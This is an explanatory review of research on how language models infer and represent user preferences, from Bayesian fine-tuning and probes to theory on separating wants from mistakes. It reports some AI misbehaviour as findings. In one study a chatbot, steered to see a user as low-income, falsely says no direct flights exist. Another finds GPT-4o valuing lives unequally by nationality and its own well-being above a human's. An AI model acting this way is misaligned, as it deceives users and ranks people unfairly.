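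They compared the models with a program called the Bayesian assistant, which starts by treating all 624 travellers as equally likely. These travellers never make mistakes, so each choice rules out every set of tastes that would have led to a different flight. No system could do better than the Bayesian assistant, but it is still often wrong because five choices may not be enough to determine what someone wants.

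| Who recommends the flight | Correct after 1 round | Correct after 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 33% | 33% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| People | 39% | 47% |
| Bayesian assistant | 58% | 81% |

Most of the language models learned little after the first round. Asking them to reason step by step didn't help much, nor did presenting the flights as plain numbers or extending the game to 30 rounds.

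People were not much better, and Llama 3 70B outperformed them, so matching a person at helping a stranger in this game takes only modest inference. But the game is unusually hard for people because many of the simulated travellers have tastes that few real travellers share, such as preferring long or expensive flights.

### Why guesses taught better than right answers

Qiu and colleagues then fine-tuned three of the smaller models on ten games for each traveller. In one version, the models learned to copy an "oracle" that knew the traveller's tastes and always recommended the right flight. In the other, they learned to copy the Bayesian assistant, including its wrong guesses. These are the results after five rounds:

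| Model | Before fine-tuning | Trained on right answers | Trained on Bayesian guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |

The models learned more from the Bayesian assistant's guesses, some of which were wrong, than from right answers. With log loss and unlimited data, right answers should be enough, but there were only 6,240 training games. After one round, even the best guess is wrong 42 per cent of the time, so the right answer often contradicts the evidence the model has, and the model can discover the best guess only by averaging over many similar histories. The Bayesian assistant has already done this averaging, so its recommendation depends only on the history. Qiu and colleagues had expected something similar, that copying educated guesses would teach a model to stay uncertain when it should.

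The skill carried over to tasks outside the training data. After learning from Bayesian guesses about flights, Gemma chose the right hotel 66 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent after training on right answers and 37 per cent before fine-tuning. In a shopping task with descriptions of real products, the figures were 73, 61 and 54 per cent. However, each game involved a new user, so these results show that the models could reuse a way of inferring preferences, but not that a model could use what it had learned about a traveller from her flights to choose her a hotel.

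The researchers also asked the models to state their beliefs, with questions such as "on a scale of 1 to 5, what is my preference for price?" They fed the answers into the Bayesian assistant's decision rule, which generally produced better recommendations than the models made directly. The answers apparently contained information about the traveller that the models did not fully use in their own recommendations.

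When 500 people took the traveller's role, the original models did well immediately but did not improve. Real travellers are fairly predictable, so a model can do well by guessing what most people want. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* gives the example of assuming everybody wants the cheapest option. The fine-tuned models improved from round to round, and those that had learned from the Bayesian assistant outperformed it. This is probably because people sometimes chose flights that contradicted their stated preferences. One such choice can lead the Bayesian assistant to rule out a traveller's true tastes, while a network that only approximates its reasoning may be less likely to do so.

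### Finding the beliefs inside

A model could make good recommendations without having anything like the Bayesian assistant's beliefs. *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examines the internals of the models that Qiu and colleagues trained. It focuses mainly on two versions of Gemma 2 9B, one trained on Bayesian guesses and the other on correct answers.

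The Bayes-trained model recommended the same flight as the Bayesian assistant 84 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for the answer-trained model. Neither model did significantly worse when the researchers changed the order of the earlier rounds, and neither should have, because the order carries no information here. The Bayes-trained model also made more sensible mistakes. When it disagreed with the Bayesian assistant, it gave an average probability of 52 per cent to the assistant's second choice and 17 per cent to its last choice, compared with 48 and 26 per cent for the answer-trained model. Both models were overconfident, giving their chosen flight an average probability of more than 70 per cent, while the Bayesian assistant gave its own choice 46 per cent.

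The researchers then trained linear probes to read the models' beliefs from their activations. For each feature, the probe predicted the probabilities that the Bayesian assistant gave to the five possible strengths of preference, with error measured by KL divergence. Treating all five strengths as equally likely would give an error between 0.62 and 0.77, depending on the feature. From the middle layers onwards, the error fell to 0.25 for the Bayes-trained model and 0.40 for the answer-trained one. Probes on the original model recovered almost none of this information, and control tasks suggested that the probes were not simply memorising the data.

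The answer-trained model's result is more informative about Shah's claim. The Bayes-trained model learned from a program that explicitly estimated θ, so its training included the results of that program's inference. The answer-trained model learned only from which flight each traveller wanted. It had no component for θ and no teacher that inferred it, yet it still developed a readable, though less accurate, estimate of each traveller's tastes.

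### Changing a belief to see what happens

To test whether the models use these estimates, Tsvilodub and colleagues replaced one belief with another. To make a model believe that the traveller likes long flights, for example, they averaged its activations over the 500 training examples in which the Bayesian assistant believed this most strongly. They then blended this average, half and half, into the model's activations in a new conversation, across eight layers and 33 tokens, starting just after the traveller's fourth choice.

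The same change in belief would lead the Bayesian assistant to switch flights in 31 to 38 per cent of conversations, depending on the feature. A model that used its belief properly would switch to the same flight in those conversations and keep its recommendation in the rest. The researchers averaged the model's success rates on these two groups, so a model that never switched flights would score 0.5.

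The Bayes-trained model scored 0.77, and random changes of the same size had almost no effect on it. The answer-trained model scored only 0.52, though the paper's breakdown by feature gives an average of 0.54. In the upper layers of the Bayes-trained model, the intervention stopped working even though probes could still read the belief there, so a belief can be decodable where the model no longer uses it.

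The answer-trained model's low score may understate how much it uses its beliefs. The layers and tokens were chosen to suit the Bayes-trained model, and other settings might have worked better for the answer-trained model. It did respond somewhat to a belief taken from the Bayes-trained model, which raised its score to 0.61. Putting the answer-trained model's belief into the Bayes-trained model lowered the latter's score to 0.61. The two models therefore seem to differ both in how good their beliefs are and in how well they act on them.

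A further test compared what each model believed with what it recommended. The researchers read the beliefs with probes and gave them to an explicit rule that calculates the expected utility of each flight and picks the best. The table shows how often each recommendation matched the Bayesian assistant's:

| Model | Its own recommendation | Explicit rule using its beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes-trained | 0.84 | 0.86 |
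| Answer-trained | 0.69 | 0.78 |

The Bayes-trained model did nearly as well as its beliefs allowed, while the answer-trained model had information about the traveller that its recommendations did not reflect. This gap doesn't show that the model ignored the information, because the explicit rule receives the flights as exact numbers and does the arithmetic perfectly, whereas the model has to extract prices and times from text. The model may also compare the flights poorly, which would explain some of the gap, and Tsvilodub and colleagues suspect that the models represent the options imprecisely.

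So a model can form a belief about what a user wants without a dedicated component, and that belief can have little influence on its behaviour. Someone who found an accurate estimate of the traveller's tastes inside the answer-trained model would still predict its recommendations poorly.

### Is there one stored estimate?

An assistant could apply Bayes' rule by updating a running belief after each choice or by considering all the choices together at the end. Both methods give the same answer, but only the first would give engineers a representation of what the user wants that persists through the conversation. Tsvilodub and colleagues tested which method the Bayes-trained model uses by blocking some of the connections through which it uses information from earlier tokens. Its agreement with the Bayesian assistant fell from 0.84 to 0.68 when it could consider all the choices together but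 not pass a belief from round to round, and to 0.56 when it had to rely on a running belief.

This suggests that the model mostly works out the traveller's tastes afresh from the whole conversation. But both restrictions did considerable damage, so neither fully describes the model's method. Changing the activations at a single token and layer had no effect on recommendations, which is further evidence that the belief is spread out.

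### Other models and messier users

The evidence that models use their beliefs is weaker for Llama and Qwen than for Gemma. Replacing the belief still worked in the Bayes-trained version of Llama, but less well, and it had almost no effect in Qwen. The explicit rule improved on the recommendations of Qwen's two versions by about the same amount, 0.07 and 0.06, so Bayesian training did not teach Qwen to use its beliefs better.

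All these models date from 2024 and have 7 to 9 billion parameters, and both research teams leave open whether the results would hold for larger models. The flights have only four features, and the main experiments use travellers who never contradict themselves. *BayesBench* (2026), which tests how models update beliefs over a conversation, covers two families of open models and leaves closed frontier models to later work. It also warns that real users may not fall into a few stable types.

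*HorizonBench* (2026) gave 25 models, including some stronger ones, a harder test of behaviour, asking about users whose preferences sometimes changed over a long history. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with 52.8 per cent correct. Guessing would give 20 per cent, and ten models scored below that. When models were wrong, they chose an outdated preference 29 per cent of the time on average, slightly more than the 25 per cent expected from choosing a wrong answer at random. All 25 did worse on preferences that had changed, but by only 2.7 percentage points on average. Failure to update therefore accounts for only a small part of their errors.

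*BASIS* (2026) tested six models and found that they inferred users' beliefs and profiles more accurately from longer records of interaction. In the flight game, by contrast, improvement plateaued early, perhaps because a choice between three flights contains fewer clues than a natural conversation.

Smaller models can also learn to do much better. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the behaviour of a Bayesian teacher that both chose questions and updated its beliefs. In one version, the model learned to write its beliefs down before acting. The trained model beat the best language model in the benchmark's published results at recommending films and on a task about hidden circuits, where it scored 97.4 per cent against 39.8 per cent. The original Llama had scored almost zero on the circuit task. A model's failure to infer what someone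 wants may therefore reflect its training more than its size.

Newer models' statements about a user are not always consistent. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six models to put prices on a person's preferences over flights, apartments and hotels. If a model estimates that someone would pay £300 for a direct flight and £220 for one with a stop, it should also estimate that £80 would compensate them for switching from the direct flight to the other. They found large and persistent inconsistencies of this kind, so no single utility function could reproduce the models' answers. A builder who treats one answer as the model's estimate of θ may get a different estimate by phrasing the question differently.

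### A chatbot's picture of its user

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied what LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open chatbot from Meta, infers about the person it is talking to. They had language models write thousands of conversations with imaginary users, then trained linear probes to read each user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the chatbot's activations. The best probes identified these traits correctly in 94 to 98 per cent of new conversations from the same collection.

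They then altered the traits. For each one, they wrote 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, and had the chatbot answer each question twice, with the trait pushed in opposite directions. GPT-4 correctly matched the answers to the settings in 93 to 100 per cent of cases. When they asked the chatbot about travel to Hawaii, it first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After they set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it claimed there were no direct flights.

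The chatbot was using a belief about what kind of person the user was, not about what she wanted. Someone with little money may still be willing to pay for a direct flight, and would certainly want to know that one existed. An internal model of the user can therefore be readable and affect the assistant's answers, yet make the assistant less helpful to her. Chen and colleagues built a dashboard that lets users see and change the four estimates, and tried it with 19 people.

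They also found that probes trained on activations from the end of the user's own message changed the answers more reliably than probes trained after the prompt "I think the [attribute] of this user is", even though the second kind read the traits slightly better. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports a similar difference between reading and changing truthfulness and sentiment in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. So if researchers push activations in a probe's direction and nothing happens, they may have pushed in the wrong direction.

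### Do the models have preferences of their own?

A model that knows what a traveller wants might still favour something else. Researchers have therefore used the same tools (utility functions and probes) to study the preferences that models express when nobody tells them whose preferences to consider.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. The models had to say which outcome they preferred. The researchers asked each question in both orders, combined the answers, and fitted a utility to every outcome using

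P(x preferred to y) = Φ[(μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)],

where μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is its variance, and Φ converts the result into a probability. If two outcomes have average utilities one point apart and each has a variance of 1, the model should choose the better one 76 per cent of the time.

Larger models fitted this pattern better. In the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples were circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. Linear probes also predicted the utilities from the models' activations, more accurately in larger models. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

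Some of the fitted values were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life and that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense".

### Does a good fit mean real values?

One criticism is that models' choices depend too much on how researchers ask. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026) cites Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), who found that scores for models' cultural values changed a lot with the format and phrasing of the questions. It also cites earlier evidence that reversing the options or negating a statement makes answers less consistent. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) tests for such effects by rewriting dilemmas, for example to count the people who die instead of those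 saved.

Mazeika and colleagues tried to cancel out the effect of the order in which the two outcomes were presented by averaging over both orders. But a model that always answers "A" then appears indifferent between the outcomes, when it may not have compared them. Averaging also doesn't remove the effects of wording.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, object that fitting a utility function to a fixed set of choices is too easy, so they tested whether the preferences extend to new cases. If a model prefers a modest gain in religious freedom to some alternative, it should also prefer a larger gain to that alternative. They took 100 of the original outcomes and wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each. They then compared all seven versions with the same 30 statements and checked whether a stronger version ever won less often than a weaker one.

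On average, only 59.5 per cent of these sequences had no reversal. Yet when the models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they chose the stronger one 97 per cent of the time. They could tell which version was better, but their other choices did not consistently reflect it. Nor did consistency rise steadily with size:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
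| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

Reasoning helped all four of these models, but it lowered the score of another, GLM-4.5, from 79.5 to 70.7 per cent.

This is a strict test, since one small dip makes a whole sequence fail. A smooth rising curve still fitted the results closely, so the models' choices mostly moved in the right direction. The test is also too lenient in one respect, because a sequence passes if its win rate never changes. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, but its average win rate is notably flat, so it may have passed partly by not responding to the stronger versions. The study is good reason to doubt that the fitted utilities are precise, but it doesn't refute the claim that they roughly describe what models choose. Its evidence on scale is weaker, as Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge, because developers often train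 small models to imitate larger ones.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked whether models' preferences affect anything besides the choices used to measure them. They fitted utilities for seven models, and these utilities predicted 94 per cent of new choices correctly. They then told the models that the sponsor of a supposed competition would fund a particular outcome if the model won. For the competition, the models wrote essays, grant abstracts and incident reports, and translated texts from Chinese. Judges compared the work without knowing which outcome the sponsor had promised to fund.

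When models competed for an outcome they ranked highly, their work beat what the same models wrote for a low-ranked outcome only 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could do better, because what they wrote when told directly to make an effort won 76.8 per cent of the time. Their failure to try harder for outcomes they preferred counts against the idea that the utilities act as general goals. But a good assistant should work equally hard whoever benefits, so the result could also mean that training has taught the models to keep their preferences out of their work. Some preferences still affected it, because the work got worse when winning would fund something harmful.

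### A preference that changes with the character

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) looked for a mechanism behind such choices. They had Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B repeatedly choose which of two tasks to complete, and fitted a utility to each task. They then trained a linear probe to predict the utilities from the models' activations. For new tasks, the predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen. The predictions remained accurate for topics that the probe had not been trained on.

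The researchers then used the probe's direction to change Gemma's choices. They added it to the activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other. The probability of choosing the first task ranged from about 1 per cent to 99 per cent, depending on which task the direction was added to and how strongly. A random direction had no effect. This is much stronger evidence that something inside the model represents how much it favours an option than a good statistical fit would be. It is also compatible with Zhou and Ackerman's findings, because a representation could determine which task a model picks without affecting how well it does the task.

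But these preferences depended on the prompt. When a prompt told Gemma to play an evil character, the same probe scored harmful responses above harmless ones. A comparison probe that used only the text of the conversation did not reverse its ranking, so the change was probably not just a response to the words in the prompt. The original probe was trained only on the default assistant, yet its scores correlated with the evil character's utilities at 0.24, while the assistant's own utilities correlated with the evil character's at −0.15. The 0.24 correlation is weak, but it suggests that the characters share part of a mechanism for ranking options. The probe therefore measures what the current character favours.

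## Can behaviour alone settle what people want?

Qiu and colleagues could check a model's guesses about a traveller's tastes because they had invented those tastes. Nobody has a known set of tastes to check against for a real traveller. An assistant has only what she does and says, and the same behaviour can fit very different accounts of what she wants.

Suppose a traveller usually leaves for the airport an hour late and, when she does, misses one flight in five. A missed flight costs her £200, so leaving late costs her £40 per trip on average. She may hate airports so much that she would pay £50 to avoid an hour in one. Or she may be willing to pay only £10, but believe that she misses one flight in fifty, so that leaving late seems to cost £4 per trip. She leaves late in both cases, but an assistant should let her carry on if she hates airports and send an earlier taxi if she misjudges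 the risk.

### Five explanations of one traveller

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how general this problem is. They model a person as a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all her biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, and any reward function can explain it if paired with a planner that ignores the reward function and produces that behaviour regardless.

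Suppose the traveller leaves early when she flies with her boss, because missing that flight would cost her £1,000. She still thinks the risk is one in fifty, so leaving late seems to cost £20, which is more than the £10 she would pay to avoid the wait. Here are five explanations of her behaviour, with the average value to her of leaving late and of leaving early:

| What she is like | Alone: late / early | With boss: late / early | How she chooses | Best taxi for her (alone, with boss) |
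|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misjudges the risk | −40 / −10 | −200 / −10 | Takes the best option, but thinks missing a flight is a tenth as likely as it is | Early, early |
| Wants nothing | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | Behaves this way whatever she wants | Any |
| Wants exactly what she does | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | Takes the best option | Late, early |
| Wants to avoid what she does | −1 / 0 | 0 / −1 | Takes the worst option | Early, late |
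| Wants to wait and to miss flights | 40 / 10 | 200 / 10 | Misjudges the risk, then takes the worst option | Late, late |

All five predict the same departures, yet between them they recommend every possible combination of taxis. Watching her for longer would not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows what she would do in every situation. Unlike some other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning, such as an unknown constant added to every reward, this one can do great harm. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem that, whatever the assistant does, some reward function would make its regret (how far it falls short of the best it could have done) at least half as large as the worst possible.

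### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

Most of these explanations are silly, but choosing the simplest would not reliably exclude them. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Because the behaviour is easy to work out from those two, no explanation can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The three explanations in the middle of the table are among the simplest available, because each adds only a line or two of code to the behaviour, such as "she wants whatever she does". The explanation that the traveller wants to miss flights is about as simple as the one that she misjudges the risk, because they differ only by a minus sign on the reward function and another on the planner.

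Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is probably more complicated than the silly ones, because it has to specify the strength of every bias. For example, irrelevant numbers can sway how much people will pay for something, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The result assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language that makes any chosen explanation short.

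This limits what the argument from simplicity can establish. The shortest program that predicts the traveller's departures on hundreds of trips may well contain her £10 dislike of waiting, the cost of each missed flight and her tenfold error about the risk. A system that learned to predict her might find all these numbers, but nothing in the program marks the £10 as a preference to respect and the tenfold error as a mistake to correct.

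People judge what others want all the time, and they often agree. From this, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what counts as wanting something and what counts as a mistake. They call these assumptions normative because observation alone can't supply them, and they hope a few would be enough to infer the rest from data.

Knowing how someone reaches a decision could also help show what they want. In one example, Alice has a strong hand at poker and matches Bob's bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his confidence that his hand is better. Her action is the same either way, but she bases it on different information. Researchers could tell the two calculations apart by looking inside Alice's brain only if they knew what its states represent.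 Researchers who probe neural networks face the same problem.

### Doing better than the person

Christiano poses a version of the problem without the practical obstacles. The task is to find any reasonable representation of roughly what a person wants, given unlimited computing power and a complete table of what she would do after any sequence of observations. He calls this the "easy goal inference problem" and considers it wide open.

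A perfectly accurate model of our traveller leaves late whenever she does, so making a model more accurate, the usual way to improve it, leads to "human mimicry and no farther", as Christiano puts it. To do better than she does, a machine needs a model of her mistakes to identify which parts of her behaviour to discard. Christiano doubts that such a model would be any easier to write than a complete model of human behaviour. It is also unclear what a person without mistakes would do. If there is a principled answer to what the human brain optimises, he thinks it is most likely something like reproductive success, which nobody wants an assistant to pursue on their behalf.

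Shah's claim was about methods that reach human intelligence. A method could match a person without separating her wants from her mistakes, so the two must be separated only when a system is supposed to surpass her. How hard they are to separate depends on the domain. Christiano accepts that simple models of error are good enough where people behave almost rationally, as in driving somewhere, but he doubts that they would work for designing a city or running a company. An assistant that finds the same seat at a lower fare needs only the assumption that paying more was an oversight, but it would need far more information to decide whether a traveller who flies to work every week is making a mistake.

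### How the assumption returns in implicit methods

Behavioural cloning requires no view about which of the traveller's departures are mistakes. The clone leaves late too, and misses one flight in five.

To do better than the traveller's own choices, the builders must choose a training signal that marks leaving late as worse. Suppose they train a policy on travellers' ratings, with no component for preferences. If they ask the traveller as she sets off, she will favour leaving late, because she expects it to cost £4 and the wait from leaving early to cost £10. If they ask after each trip, her ratings will reflect the £40 that leaving late costs her on average, and training will favour leaving early. By choosing when to ask, the builders decide which of her judgements reflects what she wants. Anyone who trains a system on an overseer's approval, as Christiano has proposed, faces the same decision.

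In meta-learning, the assumption enters through the training tasks. If the simulated travellers never make mistakes, the network will learn to treat every choice as deliberate. Simulating travellers who do make mistakes requires a good model of those mistakes. In the Minecraft study, models that simply maximised reward predicted real builders badly.

Comparisons carry an assumption too, as Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, make clear. They show that many kinds of feedback fit a single formula, in which a person makes an approximately rational choice from a set of options:

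P(c) ∝ exp(β × r(ψ(c))).

Here c is the option she chose, ψ translates it into something the machine could do, r is the reward for doing it, and β measures how reliably she picks better options. When she compares two itineraries, those are the options. When she demonstrates a task, the options are all the ways she could have done it. When she switches off a robot, the options are to switch it off or leave it alone, so her action suggests that she would rather it stand still than continue. Even a neat row of shoes by the front door is evidence of what someone wants, because somebody took the trouble to line them up.

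The formula makes it easy to combine different kinds of evidence. In Jeon and colleagues' experiments, demonstrations were the most informative while the machine had little information, and comparisons were better later, for fine-tuning. But the inference can go wrong if the machine assumes the wrong set of options. A traveller who doesn't cancel a booking seems to prefer keeping it, unless she never opened the email. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a wrong model of the person might infer a worse reward function than a designer could have written by hand.

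Direct preference optimisation uses the same formula, so if raters consistently mistake confident answers for correct ones, it will also treat their mistake as a preference.

### Learning the mistakes from data

A machine might learn people's biases along with their wants, rather than assume a particular bias. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this idea in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. To illustrate the danger of assuming the wrong bias, they describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. A machine that assumes the wrong bias might conclude that he enjoys writing late into the night, and delete his draft so that he can enjoy writing it again.

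The researchers simulated people moving around small grids towards squares with different rewards. Some planned perfectly. Others were short-sighted, gave in to nearby temptations, took long detours to avoid them, or were too confident or too cautious about where their moves would lead. Each type also had a version that acted with random noise, which made 12 in all. The researchers modelled the planner with a neural network that learned to output a person's behaviour from a map and a reward function. They could then keep the network fixed and adjust the reward function until the network's output matched what the person did.

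They tried two ways of learning the planner, both of which assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. One trained it on 7,000 tasks with known rewards and then inferred the rewards in 1,000 others. The other had no known rewards. It started with a network that imitated a perfect planner, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together, on the assumption that people are nearly rational. The table shows how much of the available reward a machine would earn by acting perfectly on the rewards it inferred:

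| How the machine modelled the person | Share of possible reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed she was perfect | 67.0% |
| Assumed she was rational apart from random noise | 79.7% |
| Learned from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned from a nearly rational starting point | 86.4% |
| Learned with no such starting point | 2.6% |

On average, learning the biases worked better than assuming the wrong ones, but the neural network planned imprecisely. With a person who planned perfectly, an exact planning algorithm earned 98.1 per cent of the possible reward, while the learned planners earned between 86 and 89 per cent. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning the biases. Their full results are more mixed. The exact algorithm did better than both learned planners with all six people who acted without noise, including the biased ones, but it earned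 less than 9 per cent of the possible reward with two of the noisy ones.

The failure in the last row is the most instructive result. When the simulated person was a perfect planner, this version predicted 72 per cent of her moves on altered maps, more than any other method (the next best reached 64 per cent), yet it was the worst at inferring what she wanted. We would expect this from Christiano's argument, because a model can predict accurately while mistaking a person's errors for her wants. The successful methods avoided this only because the researchers supplied some known rewards or assumed the person was nearly rational. The study used simulated people in simple worlds, so it is weak evidence of how well either remedy would work with real people.

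### When the model of the person is wrong

Most methods assume that a person's way of acting stays the same while the machine is watching. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) simulated people who were still learning how their world worked. There were 25 possible reward functions, and the observer initially gave the true one a probability of 4 per cent. After 181 attempts at the task, an observer that treated the learner as someone with fixed habits still gave the true function barely more than that. Treating someone with fixed habits as a learner was about as bad. But an observer that correctly assumed the person was learning often gave the true function 20 per cent or more, even when it misjudged how she learned.

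Learners can also reveal preferences that experts don't. Suppose two actions each produce an apple or a banana at random. Someone who knows this has no reason to prefer either action, so we can't infer from her choices which fruit she prefers. Someone who is still learning may get an apple and repeat the action, which suggests that she likes apples. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a similar effect with an optimist standing near a hole. A rational person would move away from the hole whichever of two rewards was larger. The optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger one, so her bias lets an observer infer what she wants, but only if the observer knows that she is an optimist.

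*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) suggests a more general assumption, called resource rationality, that people make good use of limited time and brainpower. A machine that assumed this would predict mistakes where careful thought takes a lot of time or effort, and would give more weight to decisions that people had considered for longer. According to the paper, this may avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, since it favours explanations in which people are trying to get what they want. It would certainly count against the explanation that the traveller always takes the worst option. But it does so by adding a normative assumption, which Armstrong and Mindermann say is needed. They had also considered this approach and thought it extremely difficult in practice, partly because it assumes that people's goals are roughly those of evolution.

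### Could an assistant leave beliefs and wants mixed?

Even a perfectly rational person's choices may not settle what they want. Our traveller's choice to leave late depends on the probability of missing the flight multiplied by the cost. A 2 per cent chance of losing £200 and a 20 per cent chance of losing £20 both give an expected loss of £4, so the choice is consistent with either. *Policy Alignment*, an essay by the alignment researcher Abram Demski, cites a general result that an agent's probabilities and utilities can change together in ways that leave all its decisions the same, including hypothetical ones.

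Demski proposes that a machine should not try to separate them. It should choose the action a that the person would want it to take, by maximising

Σ_s P(s | a) × U(s),

where s is a possible state of the world, U is the person's utility function and P is her own probability, not the machine's. An ordinary value learner would combine her utilities with its own beliefs. The two approaches differ when, for example, a machine is confident that a plan will turn out well, people are confident that it will turn out badly, and there is no time to find out who is right. The value learner goes ahead, while the policy-aligned machine holds back.

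A commenter objected that a machine that knows the winning lottery numbers should buy its owner a ticket, even if she would rather it didn't. Demski replied that if she thinks the machine is reliable about lotteries, she will want it to buy tickets when it is confident. If she has good reason to think it unreliable, she shouldn't want it to. The commenter also doubted that such a machine could do better than people. Demski answered that it could search for plans people wouldn't think of, and use any method of prediction that they trust more than their own judgement. But he conceded that people may trust the wrong methods. Another worry is that a machine which can change people's beliefs by explaining its plans can also change its own target.

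The proposal is attractive when the main worry is a machine's confidence, but it helps our traveller less. A policy-aligned assistant would send her taxi late, because she believes the risk is small, unless she trusts its estimate of the risk more than her own. Demski sets irrationality aside at the start and accepts that people's beliefs are probably incoherent, so the machine would still have to work out which beliefs to take seriously. Another commenter suggested a compromise in which the machine uses its own beliefs but asks the person whenever the result differs greatly from what she would have approved.

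### Are preferences the right target?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues question the goal as well as the method. They argue that people construct preferences from their values and reasons, often at the moment of choosing, so preferences are not basic facts about a person. Someone deciding whether to leave a poor democracy for a rich dictatorship may have no preference that a machine could find, since freedom and security may not share a common scale. Preferences also change. If a person's tastes drift over ten years without her becoming better informed, a machine can't determine from her behaviour which version of her to serve.

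"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes that AI systems should follow norms suited to their roles, negotiated and agreed on by the people affected, instead of trying to match people's preferences. A good assistant, for example, doesn't pretend to be certain about what someone wants. It gives her the information she needs for a hard choice but leaves the choice to her, and it may refuse to harm others on her behalf. The paper argues that developers already do something like this. When raters judge whether a chatbot's answer is helpful or harmless, they are applying a standard for chatbots, not reporting what they personally want.

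This is a serious challenge to the idea of a complete θ that covers a whole life, but a much weaker one in flight booking. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues name travel planning as a setting where people usually know how to weigh one value against another, so a reward function can be appropriate. They also accept that an assistant must learn each user's preferences separately from learning how to assist. A norm such as "respect her values, even over her immediate requests" makes learning her preferences harder, because the assistant has to distinguish her values from her requests. If developers train a system on people's judgements of good assistance, those judgements can be mistaken too.

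Norms are most useful when an assistant can't tell which explanation is right. For example, it could tell the traveller that she has missed four of the last twenty flights she left late for, and ask whether she wants an earlier taxi. It would not first have to decide whether she hates airports or misjudges the risk, and she might not have known the figure.

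## What do people gain when preferences can be read and corrected?

An assistant can tell the traveller about her four missed flights from her travel record alone. But if she wants to see and correct what the assistant has concluded about her, it needs a conclusion that she can find and understand, and changing that conclusion has to change its bookings.

*Promptile* (2026) cites an argument from earlier human–computer interaction research that good personalisation takes more than accurate inference, because people also need to see and control how a system adapts to them. Words are the obvious medium for this, since anyone can read and edit them. This benefit is separate from performance, as a readable profile of a traveller's tastes is neither necessary nor sufficient for an assistant to book good flights.

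### Notes about a user

*Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) describes a writing assistant called CIPHER that keeps notes on its user. When the user substantially edits a summary or email that CIPHER has drafted, a language model writes a short explanation of the edits, such as "concise, with bullet points". CIPHER stores this note with a numerical description of the document. When a new document arrives, CIPHER finds the most similar earlier ones, merges their notes and adds the result to the prompt, without changing the model's weights.

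GPT-4 played the user. Its hidden tastes depended on where a document came from, so it wanted bullet points for Wikipedia pages and playful storytelling for news articles, but the assistant never learned the source. The table shows how many tokens the user changed over 200 documents, using the same method of finding similar documents wherever an assistant needed one:

| What the assistant used | Summaries | Emails |
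|---|---|---|
| Nothing from earlier rounds | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One written description for all documents | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| Five similar past edits | 38,560 | 32,405 |
| Five similar past edits, inferring a preference from them each time | 40,747 | 24,292 |
| Stored notes from five similar documents (CIPHER) | 32,974 | 10,058 |
| The user's true preference | 6,573 | 1,851 |

Stored notes did better than raw examples and needed a much shorter prompt. For summaries, CIPHER processed about 300,000 tokens in total, compared with 800,000 for the assistant that reread past edits. But an assistant that used a single description of the user wrote worse summaries than one that learned nothing, because the description pushed it towards one style for every document. *CUPID* (2025) also treats preferences as dependent on context, and reports gains of 20 to 30 points when models receive the past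 sessions relevant to the current request.

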